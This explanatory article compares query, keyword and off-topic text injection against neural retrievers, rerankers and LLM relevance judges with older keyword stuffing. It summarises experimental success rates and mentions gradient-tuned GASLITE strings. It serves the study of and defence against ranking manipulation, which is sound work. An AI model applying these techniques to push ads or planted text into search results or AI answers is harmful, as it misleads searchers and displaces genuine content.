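# Query and Off-Topic Text Injection against Neural Search, Compared with Keyword Stuffing

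## What is text injection, and how do search systems score a document?

Text injection means inserting text into a document, either to make a search system rank the document higher or to show readers the inserted text in a document that already ranks well. It grew out of keyword stuffing, the practice of repeating search terms on a page to raise its rank. Keyword stuffing targeted formulas that count words, the best known of which, BM25, is still widely used. Newer search systems add neural networks, which score a document by a learned estimate of how well it fits the query. The common claim that plain insertions fool these networks more than they fool BM25 is too vague to test without specifying what text is inserted and what the document was originally about.

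Suppose someone searches for "how long do cats sleep", and the collection holds a passage that answers the question, "Adult cats sleep twelve to sixteen hours a day, mostly in short naps." A garage owner would like the same searcher to see the passage "Our garage sells used vans with low monthly payments."

| Manipulation | Starting text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Query injection | The van advert | How long do cats sleep. Our garage sells used vans with low monthly payments. |
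| Keyword injection | The van advert | Long cats sleep. Our garage sells used vans with low monthly payments. |
| Off-topic injection | The cat passage | Adult cats sleep twelve to sixteen hours a day, mostly in short naps. Our garage sells used vans with low monthly payments. |

Query injection inserts the whole search query into a passage, once or several times. Keyword injection inserts only the query's content words, leaving out words such as "how" and "do". Off-topic injection adds unrelated text to a passage that is relevant to the query. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, test all three and call the last one "sentence injection". The inserted text can go at the start, in the middle or at the end of the passage.

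The garage owner wants the same outcome from every row of the table, but the mistake the search system must make depends on the type of injection. With query or keyword injection, the passage is useless to the searcher, and only the inserted words connect it to the subject. A high score means that the system has treated the words of a question as evidence of an answer. With off-topic injection, the passage does contain the answer, so the cat sentence should earn some credit. The error, if it is one, is that the van sentence lowers the score too little. The garage owner also has to guess the query to make unrelated text look relevant. Attaching a message to relevant text instead requires finding a passage that already ranks well, and the exact query matters less.

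For the unrelated starting text, researchers use either a random passage, which is a real passage on another subject (like the van advert), or a scrambled passage, which is a string of randomly drawn words. Nobody would want to promote a scrambled passage, but it is useful as a diagnostic because the inserted query is the only intelligible part of it. In a middle case, closer to ordinary search engine optimisation, a site owner pastes the query into a page that is already partly relevant.

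### From the whole collection to a short list

Running the most accurate model on every document for every query would take too much computation, so a large search system works in stages. Before any query arrives, the system builds an index of the collection. For each query, a fast first-stage retriever scores the whole collection and keeps the best matches. A slower, more accurate model, the reranker, then rescores and reorders those matches. The system shows the top results to the user or passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer.

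*Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2020) describes keyword retrieval followed by neural reranking as the standard arrangement. The number of retrieved documents passed to the reranker varies. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) gave rerankers 1,000 candidates per query, while *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) reduced this to 100. Tamber and Lin also use the top 100 from BM25.

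An injected passage may therefore have to score well under two different methods. The plain van advert shares no words with the cat query, so BM25 scores it zero, and it would never reach a reranker that works from BM25's list.

### How BM25 counts

BM25 adds up a contribution from every query word that occurs in the document. In the version that *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of neural ranking, gives, each contribution is a weight *w* for the word, multiplied by a factor *r* for its occurrences in the document:

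$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d} w_t\; r_{t,d}$$

$$w_t=\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

$$r_{t,d}=\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_{t,d}}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)+f_{t,d}}$$

Here *q* is the query, *d* the document and *t* a word that occurs in both. *N* is the number of documents in the collection, and *n<sub>t</sub>*, the document frequency, is the number that contain *t*. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight. *f<sub>t,d</sub>*, the term frequency, is the number of times *t* occurs in *d*. *l<sub>d</sub>* is the length of the document and *L* the average length in the collection. Engineers choose *k<sub>1</sub>*, which controls how quickly the gain from repeating a word levels off, and *b*, between 0 and 1, which controls how much the formula penalizes long documents.

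With *k<sub>1</sub>* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, both within the usual range, and a passage of average length, the factor *r* is 1.0 for one occurrence of a word, 1.38 for two, 1.57 for three and 1.96 for ten, and it never reaches 2.2. Repeating a word therefore helps, but the second copy adds far less than the first. Adding enough unrelated text to double the passage's length lowers *r* for a single occurrence from 1.0 to 0.71. One extra sentence has a much smaller effect. In a collection whose passages average 58 words, adding a 17-word sentence lowers *r* only to 0.89.

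The logarithm gives common words little weight, which matters when comparing query injection with keyword injection. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, a word found in 1,000 of them has a weight of about 9.1 (using natural logarithms), and a word found in a million has a weight of about 2.1. A word found in more than half of the passages would get a negative weight, but many implementations adjust the formula to prevent this. Words like "how" and "do" therefore add little to a document's score, so BM25 should score the first two rows of the table similarly.

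BM25 also ignores word order, so it gives a sensible passage the same score as the same words shuffled. And it can't match a query to a document that uses different words for the same thing, a problem called vocabulary mismatch. This weakness was a major argument for neural models.

### How neural models compute a score

A dual encoder turns the query into one list of numbers (a vector) and the passage into another, and compares the two. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built theirs from two copies of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Each copy outputs 768 numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors:

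$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

*E<sub>Q</sub>* is the query encoder and *E<sub>P</sub>* is the passage encoder. The system computes all passage vectors in advance, so at search time it only has to encode the query and find the nearest vectors. That makes a dual encoder fast enough for first-stage retrieval over millions of passages. The drawback is that the system must encode the whole passage, including both cats and vans, as a single vector before it receives the query.

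During training, the encoders learn to give a question a higher dot product with a passage that answers it than with passages that do not. Karpukhin and colleagues included among the wrong passages some that BM25 ranks high because they contain most of the question's words, though not the answer. In their example, such a model can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage that uses only the word "villain". On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their retriever put a passage with the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of test questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, where annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passages, with 68.8% against 63.2% for the dual encoder. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute this to SQuAD questions borrowing the wording of their passages, which favors BM25's word matching. Query injection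 artificially creates the same kind of overlap between query and passage.

Late interaction keeps more detail. ColBERT, the model that Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, introduced, stores one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of one for the whole passage. For every query token it finds the most similar token anywhere in the document, and it adds up these maxima:

$$S_{q,d}=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;E_{q_i}\cdot E_{d_j}^{\top}$$

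*E<sub>q<sub>i</sub></sub>* is the vector of the query's *i*-th token, and *E<sub>d<sub>j</sub></sub>* is the vector of the document's *j*-th token. In the example, "sleep" in the query would match "sleep" in the cat passage, and the tokens of the van sentence would probably not provide the maximum for any query token. They still affect the score indirectly, because BERT computes each token's vector using the text around it.

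A cross-encoder takes query and passage as a single input and outputs one score. It can compare every word of the one with every word of the other, but nothing about the pair can be ready in advance. Khattab and Zaharia cite estimates that rankers of this type, built on BERT, cost 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as earlier models, which is why they work only on a short list. The example that matters most for injection studies is monoT5, from Nogueira and colleagues. It uses T5, a Google model that turns one text into another. The input consists of the query, the document and the word "Relevant", each part with a label, and training teaches the model to continue with "true" or "false". The score is the probability of "true" when those two words are the only options:

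$$\text{score}(q,d)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

where *z* is the raw value that the model assigns to each word. Every candidate gets its score separately, without reference to its rivals. The gain in accuracy is large. Reranking BM25's candidates with the large version of T5 raised the mean reciprocal rank (one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, averaged over queries, with only the top ten counting) from 0.184 to 0.383.

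### The test collection and its grades

That last comparison comes from MS MARCO, which most of the injection experiments also use. It holds 8,841,823 short passages from web pages that Microsoft's search engine Bing returned for real user queries. Tamber and Lin report an average of 58 words and 3.5 sentences per passage. *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) gives the average query length as 7.5 terms. Pasting one query into a typical passage therefore adds little text, but three copies would make up more than a quarter of the resulting text.

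MS MARCO has hundreds of thousands of training queries, but usually only one passage per query with a label as relevant. For testing, researchers prefer the Deep Learning track of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US standards agency NIST runs. It uses the same passages with far more thorough grading of a few queries: 43 in the *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) and 54 a year later. In the 2019 set, MacAvaney and colleagues count an average of 215 graded passages per query. Human assessors gave each of them one of four grades:

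| Grade | Label | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | "has nothing to do with the query" |
| 1 | Related | "seems related to the query but does not answer it" |
| 2 | Highly relevant | has "some answer for the query", though perhaps "a bit unclear, or hidden amongst extraneous information" |
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | "is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer" |

For measures that need a yes-or-no judgment, Craswell and colleagues count grades 2 and 3 as relevant and grades 0 and 1 as not relevant. The label for grade 1, "Related", can therefore be misleading, and NIST warns users on its *TREC 2019* data page that it does not mean relevant.

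An LLM judge is a large language model that grades search results in place of a human assessor. Its prompt contains the four definitions, one query and one passage, and instructs the model to return a grade. Tamber and Lin took their prompt from *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi and colleagues, 2025) and require a number with no explanation. Another prompt in that study also asks the model to explain its choice. Researchers usually use the judge to evaluate results from outside the search pipeline. Its task is easier than a ranker's in one respect, because it can answer "irrelevant", while a ranker has to put the candidates in some order even if all of them are poor.

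### What counts as success

For retrievers and rerankers, the usual measures are R@1 and R@5, the shares of manipulated passages that rank first and in the top five. Retrievers rank the passage against the whole collection, while rerankers rank it among BM25's 100 candidates, so small differences between the two columns mean little. Tamber and Lin add the manipulated passage to the collection without removing the original. This makes R@1 a severe test for off-topic injection, because they start with the passage that the model already scores highest, and the altered copy must outscore the original to rank first.

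For LLM judges, S@3 is the share of manipulated passages that get grade 3, and S@2+ is the share that get at least grade 2. When a query or keywords are injected into an unrelated passage, a grade of 2 or 3 is clearly wrong. With off-topic injection, a 2 is easier to justify. A passage that answers the question and then discusses vans fits the wording of grade 2 rather well, including the mention of "extraneous information", so a judge that gives it a 2 has arguably followed its instructions. A 3 is hard to defend because it requires a passage "dedicated to the query". S@3 is therefore the more useful measure for off-topic injection.

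The samples are modest. The two TREC years together have 97 queries, with five manipulated passages for each, or 485 passages per setting. A reported rate of 0.2% therefore represents one passage.

Some studies measure how far documents move in the ranking instead of where they end up. Mean rank shift is the average number of places that documents fall after their text is changed, with rises counted as negative. If one document drops from 4th to 9th and another climbs from 10th to 7th, the shifts are +5 and −3, and the mean is +1. The same manipulation can produce both a positive mean shift and a high R@5. For example, if someone adds an advert to a relevant passage and the passage slips from first place to third, its shift is +2, but the advert is now third in the results.

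## What did keyword stuffing do to earlier search engines, and what contained it?

Early search engines such as WebCrawler, AltaVista and Lycos ranked pages mainly by the words in their text and web addresses, both of which a page's owner controls. Castillo and Davison (2011) describe in *Adversarial Web Search* how spammers generated millions of pages filled with repetitions and variants of the terms they wanted to rank for. The problem outlasted those engines. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) reported in *Web Spam Taxonomy* that a major search engine's second result for "Kaiser pharmacy" came from a supposed dictionary site. The site repeated a few lines of useful text across thousands of pages and offered nothing to people looking for a pharmacy.

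### The kinds of term spam

Spammers tried to exploit some version of TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25. The formula multiplies each query word's share of the page's text (TF) by a measure of the word's rarity (IDF), then adds the products. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" accounts for 6 of a page's 30 words and occurs in 4 of the collection's 40 documents, so it contributes 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. Spammers can't change how rare a word is across the web, so they increase its share of the page. They may want a high score on one query or a nonzero score on as many queries as possible.

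Repeating a few terms raises a page's score on one query. Dumping adds a large number of unrelated words, sometimes a whole dictionary, so that the page matches many queries. It works best for obscure words, because so few other pages contain them that even a poor page can rank near the top. Weaving scatters spam terms through text copied from elsewhere, such as a news article, producing sentences like "Remember not only airfare to say the right plane tickets thing". The copied text dilutes the repetition that a filter would look for, and if its subject is rare, it may also attract searches for that subject. Phrase stitching joins sentences from different sources, so that the page may appear for queries on any of their subjects.

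Query injection and keyword injection resemble repetition and weaving, except that they target one particular search. Off-topic injection has no exact counterpart in this list. Stitching is closest because it also puts unrelated sentences side by side. But a stitched page is filler meant to attract visits, while off-topic injection uses relevant text to carry a message.

Spammers also chose where to put their terms. Search engines usually gave extra weight to words in a page's title, so spammers stuffed titles. They stuffed the keywords meta tag, a field in the page's code that browsers don't display, so heavily that by 2005 search engines gave such tags low priority or ignored them. Some built long web addresses from search terms, such as "buy-canon-rebel-20d-lens-case" followed by a domain name. Others stuffed anchor text, the clickable words of a link, which search engines treat as a description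 of the linked page, so the spam sits on a different page from the one it promotes.

Stuffed text puts readers off, so spammers often hid it. The simplest method was to print it in the same color as the background. With cloaking, the web server sent one page to the search engine's crawler (the program that collects pages) and another to human visitors. Redirection sent visitors to a different page as soon as the stuffed one loaded.

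Estimates of how much of the web was spam vary. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina cite hand-checked samples from 2002 and 2003 in which 6.9% and 8.1% of pages were spam, and another in which 18% of sites were. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) found that 13.8% of a sample of 17,168 English pages collected by Microsoft's search engine in August 2004 were spam, even though the crawler had already screened some out. The rate was about 70% for .biz pages and zero for .edu pages. All these figures include link spam and other tricks as well as keyword stuffing.

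### What BM25 limits, and what it misses

BM25 weakens the crudest of these methods. The example uses a query of seven equally rare words and a collection whose passages average 60 words, with *k<sub>1</sub>* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75. Because the words have equal weight, the factor *r*, BM25's credit for a word's occurrences, is enough to compare passages. The last column shows the word's plain share of the text, as in the TF-IDF example, scaled so that the top row equals 1.

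| Passage | Length in words | Copies of each query word | BM25 credit per query word | Plain TF, relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, average length | 60 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average length, more repetition | 60 | 3 | 1.57 | 3.00 |
| Unrelated, query added once at the start | 67 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated, query added three times at the start | 81 | 3 | 1.46 | 2.22 |
| Relevant, 20 off-topic words added | 80 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

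Tripling the copies in a passage of fixed length triples the score under plain TF but raises it by only 57% under BM25. Repeatedly pasting the whole query into the unrelated passage can't bring the BM25 score close to its ceiling of 2.2, because each copy also lengthens the passage. Ten copies give a score of 1.80, and further copies can't raise it above 1.99.

But the first copy raises the score most, taking the unrelated passage from zero to 0.95 per query word, just below a relevant passage that contains every query word. Real relevant passages often lack some of those words. One of average length that contains four of the seven words, once each, averages 0.57 per query word, well below the stuffed passage. BM25 ignores word order, so it cannot detect that the seven pasted words are out of place.

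The formula does penalize off-topic injection. Adding twenty unrelated words lowers the relevant passage's score by 12%, about half the reduction under plain TF. Whether the passage drops in the ranking depends on how close the competing passages' scores are. The penalty is the same whatever the unrelated words are about, so a useful detail about cats that uses none of the query's words lowers the score as much as an equally long advert for vans.

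These properties are deliberate. Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004), in *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, wrote down six conditions, or axioms, that any reasonable ranking formula should meet. Two of them bear directly on injection. Let *S*(*q*, *d*) be the score of document *d* for query *q*, and let *d* + *t* be the same document with one more copy of the word *t*:

$$S(q,\,d+t)>S(q,\,d)\quad\text{if } q=\{t\}$$

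$$S(q,\,d+u)\le S(q,\,d)\quad\text{if } u\notin q$$

Under the upper condition, adding a copy of the query word must raise the score, even though it makes the document longer. Under the lower condition, adding a word *u* that is not in the query must not raise the score. Fang and colleagues state the upper condition only for one-word queries. In longer queries, it can fail when the added word is very common, because that word's small contribution may not offset the effect of the extra length on the other query words.

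Another axiom requires each further copy of a word to add less than the one before, so among equally rare words, covering more of the query raises the score more than repeating one part of it. In the example above, adding each of the seven words once to the unrelated passage gives a total credit of 6.68, while using the same space to add one of them seven times gives only 1.85. To avoid penalizing length too harshly, a separate axiom requires that joining a document to a copy of itself not lower its score. Under BM25, duplicating the average-length relevant passage in full raises its score from 1.00 to 1.07.

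Fang and colleagues show that BM25 meets the conditions on repetition and length as long as the query's words have positive weights. The original formula gives very common words negative weights, so an extra copy of one of these words can lower the score.

The upper condition practically requires a formula to reward keyword stuffing. If an author writes a document for readers, more mentions of the query word usually make it a better match. The axioms, which treat a text as an unordered bag of words, cannot express that the author may have written it for the search engine. Fang and colleagues call their conditions necessary but not sufficient. A ranking formula can satisfy them and still promote the van advert, so protection against stuffing had to come from outside the formula.

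### Links and trust

Later search engines ranked pages by authority as well as relevance to the query. A page's authority score does not depend on the query and comes largely from other people's links. PageRank, the best-known method, treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. A stuffed page can therefore match the query perfectly and still rank low because no one links to it. Anchor text also helped because it often consists of other people's words about the page.

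Spammers responded by creating artificial links. They built link farms, which are large groups of pages that link to one another or to a target page, and posted links in blog comments and guest books. Castillo and Davison cite a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 ranked there because of link manipulation. People also manipulated anchor text. During the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers coordinated their links so that several search engines returned George W. Bush's home page first for "miserable failure".

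One countermeasure starts from reputable sites and follows their links outward, because reputable pages seldom link to spam. It can work against any kind of spam page, whatever its text. Links therefore made stuffing less profitable, though still harmful, and shifted much of the contest to links themselves, which take more effort to manipulate than the words on one's own page. BM25 and the neural models described earlier score text alone, so testing injected text on them doesn't show how link analysis would affect the results.

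### Content filters and spam scores

Mass-produced spam is also statistically unusual. Ntoulas and colleagues labeled their 17,168 sampled pages by hand and looked for measurements that separate spam from the rest. One was how much a page shrinks when compressed. A program such as GZIP replaces repeated text with a short reference to the first copy, so repetitive pages shrink more. Of the sampled pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. Pages with titles of 24 words or more were also more likely than not to be spam, though only 1.2% of all pages had titles that long.

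To catch pages made of random words, they measured how usual a page's three-word sequences are:

$$\text{IndepLH}=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(g_i)$$

Here *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g<sub>k</sub>* are the overlapping three-word sequences on the page, and *P*(*g*) is the frequency of a sequence in the whole collection. A high value means the page consists of rare sequences, as a string of dictionary words would. Spam was more common at both ends of the scale, and Ntoulas and colleagues think the spam at the low end is repetitive text.

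None of these measurements works well alone. Compression, the best of them, found 660 of the 2,364 spam pages (27.9%) and wrongly flagged 364 legitimate ones. Combining all of them in a set of decision trees worked far better. The trees found 2,037 spam pages (86.2%) and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate ones, so 91.1% of the pages they flagged were spam. These results come from a single crawl, so they don't measure how long the filter would keep working once spammers adapted to it. The method also suits pages stuffed in bulk, since one seven-word query in an otherwise normal text would hardly change these statistics.

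The clearest measurement of spam's effect on text-based ranking comes from Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2011), in *Efficient and effective spam filtering and re-ranking for large web datasets*. They used ClueWeb09, a collection of about a billion web pages from early 2009 that TREC used for its web search tests. One of their two teams ran 67 trial queries through a method that used only page content, then sampled 756 pages from the top-ten results. Of these, 612 (81%) were spam or worthless junk.

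They then gave each of the roughly 500 million English pages a spam score. Their classifier estimated the odds that a page was spam from the four-character strings that occurred on it, ignoring words and links. Scoring the whole set took 48 hours on a standard PC. They built one batch of training examples without human labels by searching for 1,000 popular queries, the most popular being "britney spears", and counting every top-ten result as spam, on the theory that spammers target popular searches.

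Discarding the pages with the worst scores improved nearly every system that had taken part in the 2009 test. Cormack and colleagues' own simple word-based system had been the worst entry on the full collection, with an estimated 8% of its top-ten results relevant. After they removed the spammiest 70% of the pages, the same ranking method reached 44%, higher than the best entry had achieved without the filter. The gain shows how badly word matching performs on the open web without a filter, but it doesn't measure the effect of keyword stuffing alone, because their definition of spam includes pages that are merely bad.

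Filtering with the same type of score can make results worse on another collection. Gallagher, Mackenzie and Culpepper tested the scores in *Revisiting Spam Filtering in Web Search* (2018), using 50-million-page subsets of ClueWeb09 and its successor, ClueWeb12. They measured NDCG@10, which rewards a system for placing the most relevant pages highest among its top ten. For a simple word-based system, removing pages below the 50th percentile raised NDCG@10 on the ClueWeb09 subset from 0.150 to 0.182. On the ClueWeb12 subset, it lowered NDCG@10 from 0.225 to 0.193 for one set of queries and from 0.355 to 0.318 for another.

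Gallagher and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from how the subsets were made. The older one contains the first 50 million English pages the crawler collected, including much of Wikipedia, so it has many pages with good scores. The newer one samples every 14th document. The researchers advise against filtering either collection with these scores. Even on the older subset, discarding everything below the 70th percentile made results clearly worse for 56 queries while improving 79.

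### Written policies

Search engines also publish rules and penalize sites that break them, including otherwise respectable ones. Castillo and Davison cite the German sites of BMW and Ricoh, which Google temporarily removed from its index in 2006, as examples of good content combined with spam techniques.

Google's current policy defines keyword stuffing as filling a page with keywords or numbers to manipulate rankings. Its examples include blocks of text listing the cities a page is trying to rank for, and words or phrases repeated "so often that it sounds unnatural". The policy also covers most of the other older spam techniques, including white text on a white background, cloaking, link spam and pages that combine content from other sites without adding value. Google detects violations with automated systems and, where needed, human review. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or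 disappear from the results.

On May 15, 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Search to its definition of spam. The change applied existing rules and introduced no new ones, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the policies work. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* describes a constant game of cat-and-mouse in which the company is careful about how much it reveals about its systems. The policies' wording also fits some kinds of injection better than others. Pasting a query into a page once is hardly "filling" it with keywords, although Google reserves the right to act against any spam practice it detects, listed or not. The closest parallel to off-topic injection is the rule against placing third-party content on an established site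 mainly to benefit from that site's ranking, such as a page about the "best casinos" on a medical site. The parallel is imperfect because that rule protects the reputation of a whole site, and off-topic injection exploits the relevance of a single passage.

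## Can an unrelated passage reach the top by carrying the query?

Dual encoders and cross-encoders don't count words, so no formula predicts how far a pasted query will lift an unrelated passage. Tamber and Lin published the most detailed measurements in December 2025. In the dual encoders they tested, adding one copy of the query to an ordinary web passage usually had little effect on its rank, but adding three copies often put it near the top.

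### The experiment

Tamber and Lin tested five dual encoders and four cross-encoders. The dual encoders are BGE-base and BGE-large, which differ in size; E5-unsup, which was trained only on pairs of texts collected from the web; E5-sup, which was also trained on labeled search data; and Arctic-base. The cross-encoders are monoT5 in two sizes (220 million and 770 million parameters); RankT5-base, which starts from the same T5 model but uses another training method; and MiniLM, which has 33 million parameters.

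For each of the 97 TREC queries, the researchers drew five random passages from MS MARCO and made five scrambled passages of matching length. They inserted the query or its keywords one to three times at the start of each passage, usually the most effective place. They tested each altered passage separately, so the attacker never had more than one passage in the ranking. The test also assumes that the attacker knows the exact query.

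The figures for dual encoders and cross-encoders are not directly comparable. The dual encoders rank the altered passage against all 8.8 million others, but the cross-encoders rank it within a list of 100 that lacks any good answer BM25 missed. An equally vulnerable cross-encoder would therefore tend to seem more vulnerable than a dual encoder.

The table gives R@1 in percent, with R@5 in brackets. All columns except the last use random passages.

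| Model | Type | Query once | Query twice | Query three times | Keywords three times | Query three times, scrambled passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | Dual encoder | 0.4 (1.6) | 9.3 (28.5) | 17.5 (42.9) | 6.6 (19.4) | 43.5 (74.6) |
| BGE-large | Dual encoder | 0.0 (1.4) | 6.6 (19.6) | 12.0 (34.0) | 5.8 (15.1) | 38.6 (73.4) |
| E5-sup | Dual encoder | 0.0 (0.0) | 9.9 (31.3) | 20.4 (46.8) | 9.1 (31.8) | 22.7 (53.4) |
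| E5-unsup | Dual encoder | 6.8 (18.4) | 9.1 (28.7) | 14.6 (37.5) | 4.9 (13.2) | 47.8 (72.2) |
| Arctic-base | Dual encoder | 0.6 (4.3) | 10.9 (34.8) | 16.3 (42.5) | 7.2 (24.7) | 30.5 (63.3) |
| MiniLM | Cross-encoder | 13.0 (36.9) | 21.9 (49.1) | 24.7 (50.9) | 13.4 (37.9) | 20.2 (48.0) |
| MonoT5-base | Cross-encoder | 7.6 (26.6) | 23.1 (51.8) | 29.3 (61.2) | 19.8 (42.5) | 32.8 (65.6) |
| MonoT5-large | Cross-encoder | 4.5 (25.6) | 20.6 (48.9) | 27.2 (57.1) | 13.0 (31.8) | 39.0 (72.8) |
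| RankT5-base | Cross-encoder | 1.9 (8.5) | 10.9 (34.6) | 15.7 (42.5) | 15.3 (34.6) | 23.3 (51.8) |

### One copy and three copies

With one copy of the query, four of the five dual encoders ranked the random passage first at most 0.6% of the time (three of 485 passages). E5-sup never ranked one in its top five. With three copies, all five encoders ranked the passage first in 12% to 20% of cases and in the top five in 34% to 47%. The study's abstract describes all these models as "highly vulnerable". That description is fair for three copies, but wrong for most of the dual encoders when a random web passage contains only one.

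Cross-encoders responded to fewer insertions. After one insertion, MiniLM ranked 13.0% of the passages first and 36.9% in its top five. For cross-encoders, the second copy usually added more than the third. With MonoT5-base, for instance, the share rose from 7.6% to 23.1% and then to 29.3%.

The amount of inserted text probably explains part of this. At average query and passage lengths, one query makes up roughly a tenth of the altered passage, and three make up about a quarter. Even so, one copy can raise a dual encoder's score for the passage a great deal and still leave it far from the top five, because a passage moves up only when its score overtakes a competitor's.

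One copy of the query rarely fooled any dual encoder except E5-unsup. Tamber and Lin suggest that training may explain the difference, since the others had all learned from search datasets such as MS MARCO. But with three copies, E5-sup, which had that training, ranked the passage first more often than E5-unsup did (20.4% against 14.6%).

### Keywords, scrambled passages and model size

Keyword injection worked less well than query injection. With three insertions, it put the random passage first for BGE-base in 6.6% of cases, compared with 17.5% for the full query. The two methods performed almost equally well only on RankT5-base.

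Some of the difference may come from length, because a list of keywords is shorter than the query. In "how long do cats sleep", three of the five words are content words, so three copies of the keywords are nearly as long as two copies of the query. Comparing those two settings narrows the gap considerably, to 6.6% with keywords and 9.3% with the full query for BGE-base, and 19.8% and 23.1% for MonoT5-base. The full query is still more effective for eight of the nine models, so words like "how" and "do", or the natural phrasing they complete, seem to contribute to the effect on neural models.

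Scrambled passages were easier to promote than real ones for every model except MiniLM. With three copies of the query, BGE-base had an R@1 of 17.5% for random passages and 43.5% for scrambled ones. Tamber and Lin are not sure why, but one possibility they raise is that a meaningless string has no subject of its own to compete with the query, whereas a real passage about used vans does. The random-passage columns are a better guide to what an advertiser could achieve.

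Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. When the query was inserted into random passages, the larger model in each pair was slightly more resistant at every number of copies. With scrambled passages, however, MonoT5-large was more vulnerable than the smaller monoT5 model each time. Several of these gaps are only two or three percentage points and, with 97 distinct queries, could easily be chance.

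Tamber and Lin checked which passages ranked first for BGE-large and which for MonoT5-large, though they did not run a retriever and a reranker in sequence. A substantial number ranked first for both, so a neural reranker can't be relied on to catch what a neural retriever lets through.

### The same trick on other collections

The TREC queries are a hard case for the attacker. Tamber and Lin repeated the test on five specialized collections, placing one copy of the query at the start of a random passage.

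| Collection | Queries | Passages | BGE-large R@1 | MonoT5-large R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMATE-FEVER | Claims about climate change | 5,416,593 | 18.1% | 98.9% |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 5,183 | 18.1% | 85.2% |
| FiQA | Finance | 57,638 | 2.8% | 74.6% |
| NFCorpus | Health | 3,633 | 3.5% | 50.8% |
| TREC-COVID | COVID-19 research | 171,332 | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| MS MARCO, TREC 2020 | Web search | 8,841,823 | 0.0% | 4.8% |
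| MS MARCO, TREC 2019 | Web search | 8,841,823 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

When one copy of the query was added to an irrelevant passage, MonoT5-large ranked that passage first for nearly every CLIMATE-FEVER query. On SciFact, it always ranked the altered passage in its top five. The effect was much weaker in the web search results.

Tamber and Lin point out that the queries in the two most vulnerable collections are claims, which plausibly explains part of the vulnerability. Unlike a pasted question, a pasted claim asserts something about the query's subject, so a model used to find text that supports or discusses the claim may well score the passage as relevant. This doesn't account for FiQA, whose queries are not claims.

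Collection size doesn't explain the pattern either, since CLIMATE-FEVER has more than five million passages. Query length doesn't explain it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives average query lengths of 10.8 words for FiQA and 10.6 for TREC-COVID, yet MonoT5-large was five times as likely to rank the injected passage first on FiQA.

Chang and colleagues offer a more general account. An altered passage reaches the top *K* results if

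$$\text{sim}(q,\;x+p)>s_K(q)$$

where *q* is the query, *x* the inserted text, *p* the passage that carries it, and *s<sub>K</sub>*(*q*) the score of the *K*-th best genuine passage. They call this last quantity the competition level. If a collection holds many close matches for a query, the bar is high, and if it holds few, even a clumsy insertion can clear it.

Their evidence for this comes from inserted strings that a search algorithm had tuned to the embedding model, so the success rates don't apply to plain queries, but the ordering of the collections is still informative. Of the five collections that both studies tested, tuned strings of five tokens did worst on TREC-COVID (7.6% in the top five) and MS MARCO (35.3%), compared with 98.6% on SciFact. Pasted queries also did worst on TREC-COVID and MS MARCO, so much of the difference seems to come from the collection and its queries, whatever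 text the attacker inserts.

Training may also matter. BGE-large and MonoT5-large were both trained on MS MARCO, so the TREC queries are closer to their training data than the specialized collections are.

### Starting from fifth place

Site owners more often want to move a page that already ranks fairly well to the top. To simulate this, Tamber and Lin took the passage each model ranked fifth and inserted the query once at the start.

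A single insertion moved 54.6% of these fifth-ranked passages to first place for BGE-large and 71.1% for MonoT5-large. The same insertion in a random passage had succeeded in 0.0% and 4.5% of cases, respectively. None of the fifth-ranked passages fell out of the top five.

A fifth-ranked passage already scores close to the threshold in the inequality above, so a small increase is enough. Injecting the query into such a passage is probably the most practically important form of query injection, because it needs no repetition and leaves a page that reads almost normally. It is also the least harmful to the searcher, since a passage that ranks fifth out of 8.8 million is often a reasonable answer already. The harm falls mainly on the four pages it overtakes.

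### Short texts and newer models

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) presents GASLITE, an attack that uses a model's internal gradients to choose a string of tokens that pulls a passage's vector toward the query's. GASLITE put its passage first for every query tested on the paper's nine main models. That result depends on access to the model's weights and on strings that mostly read as nonsense. It doesn't measure what a pasted query can do, so it doesn't contradict the low figures for a single copy.

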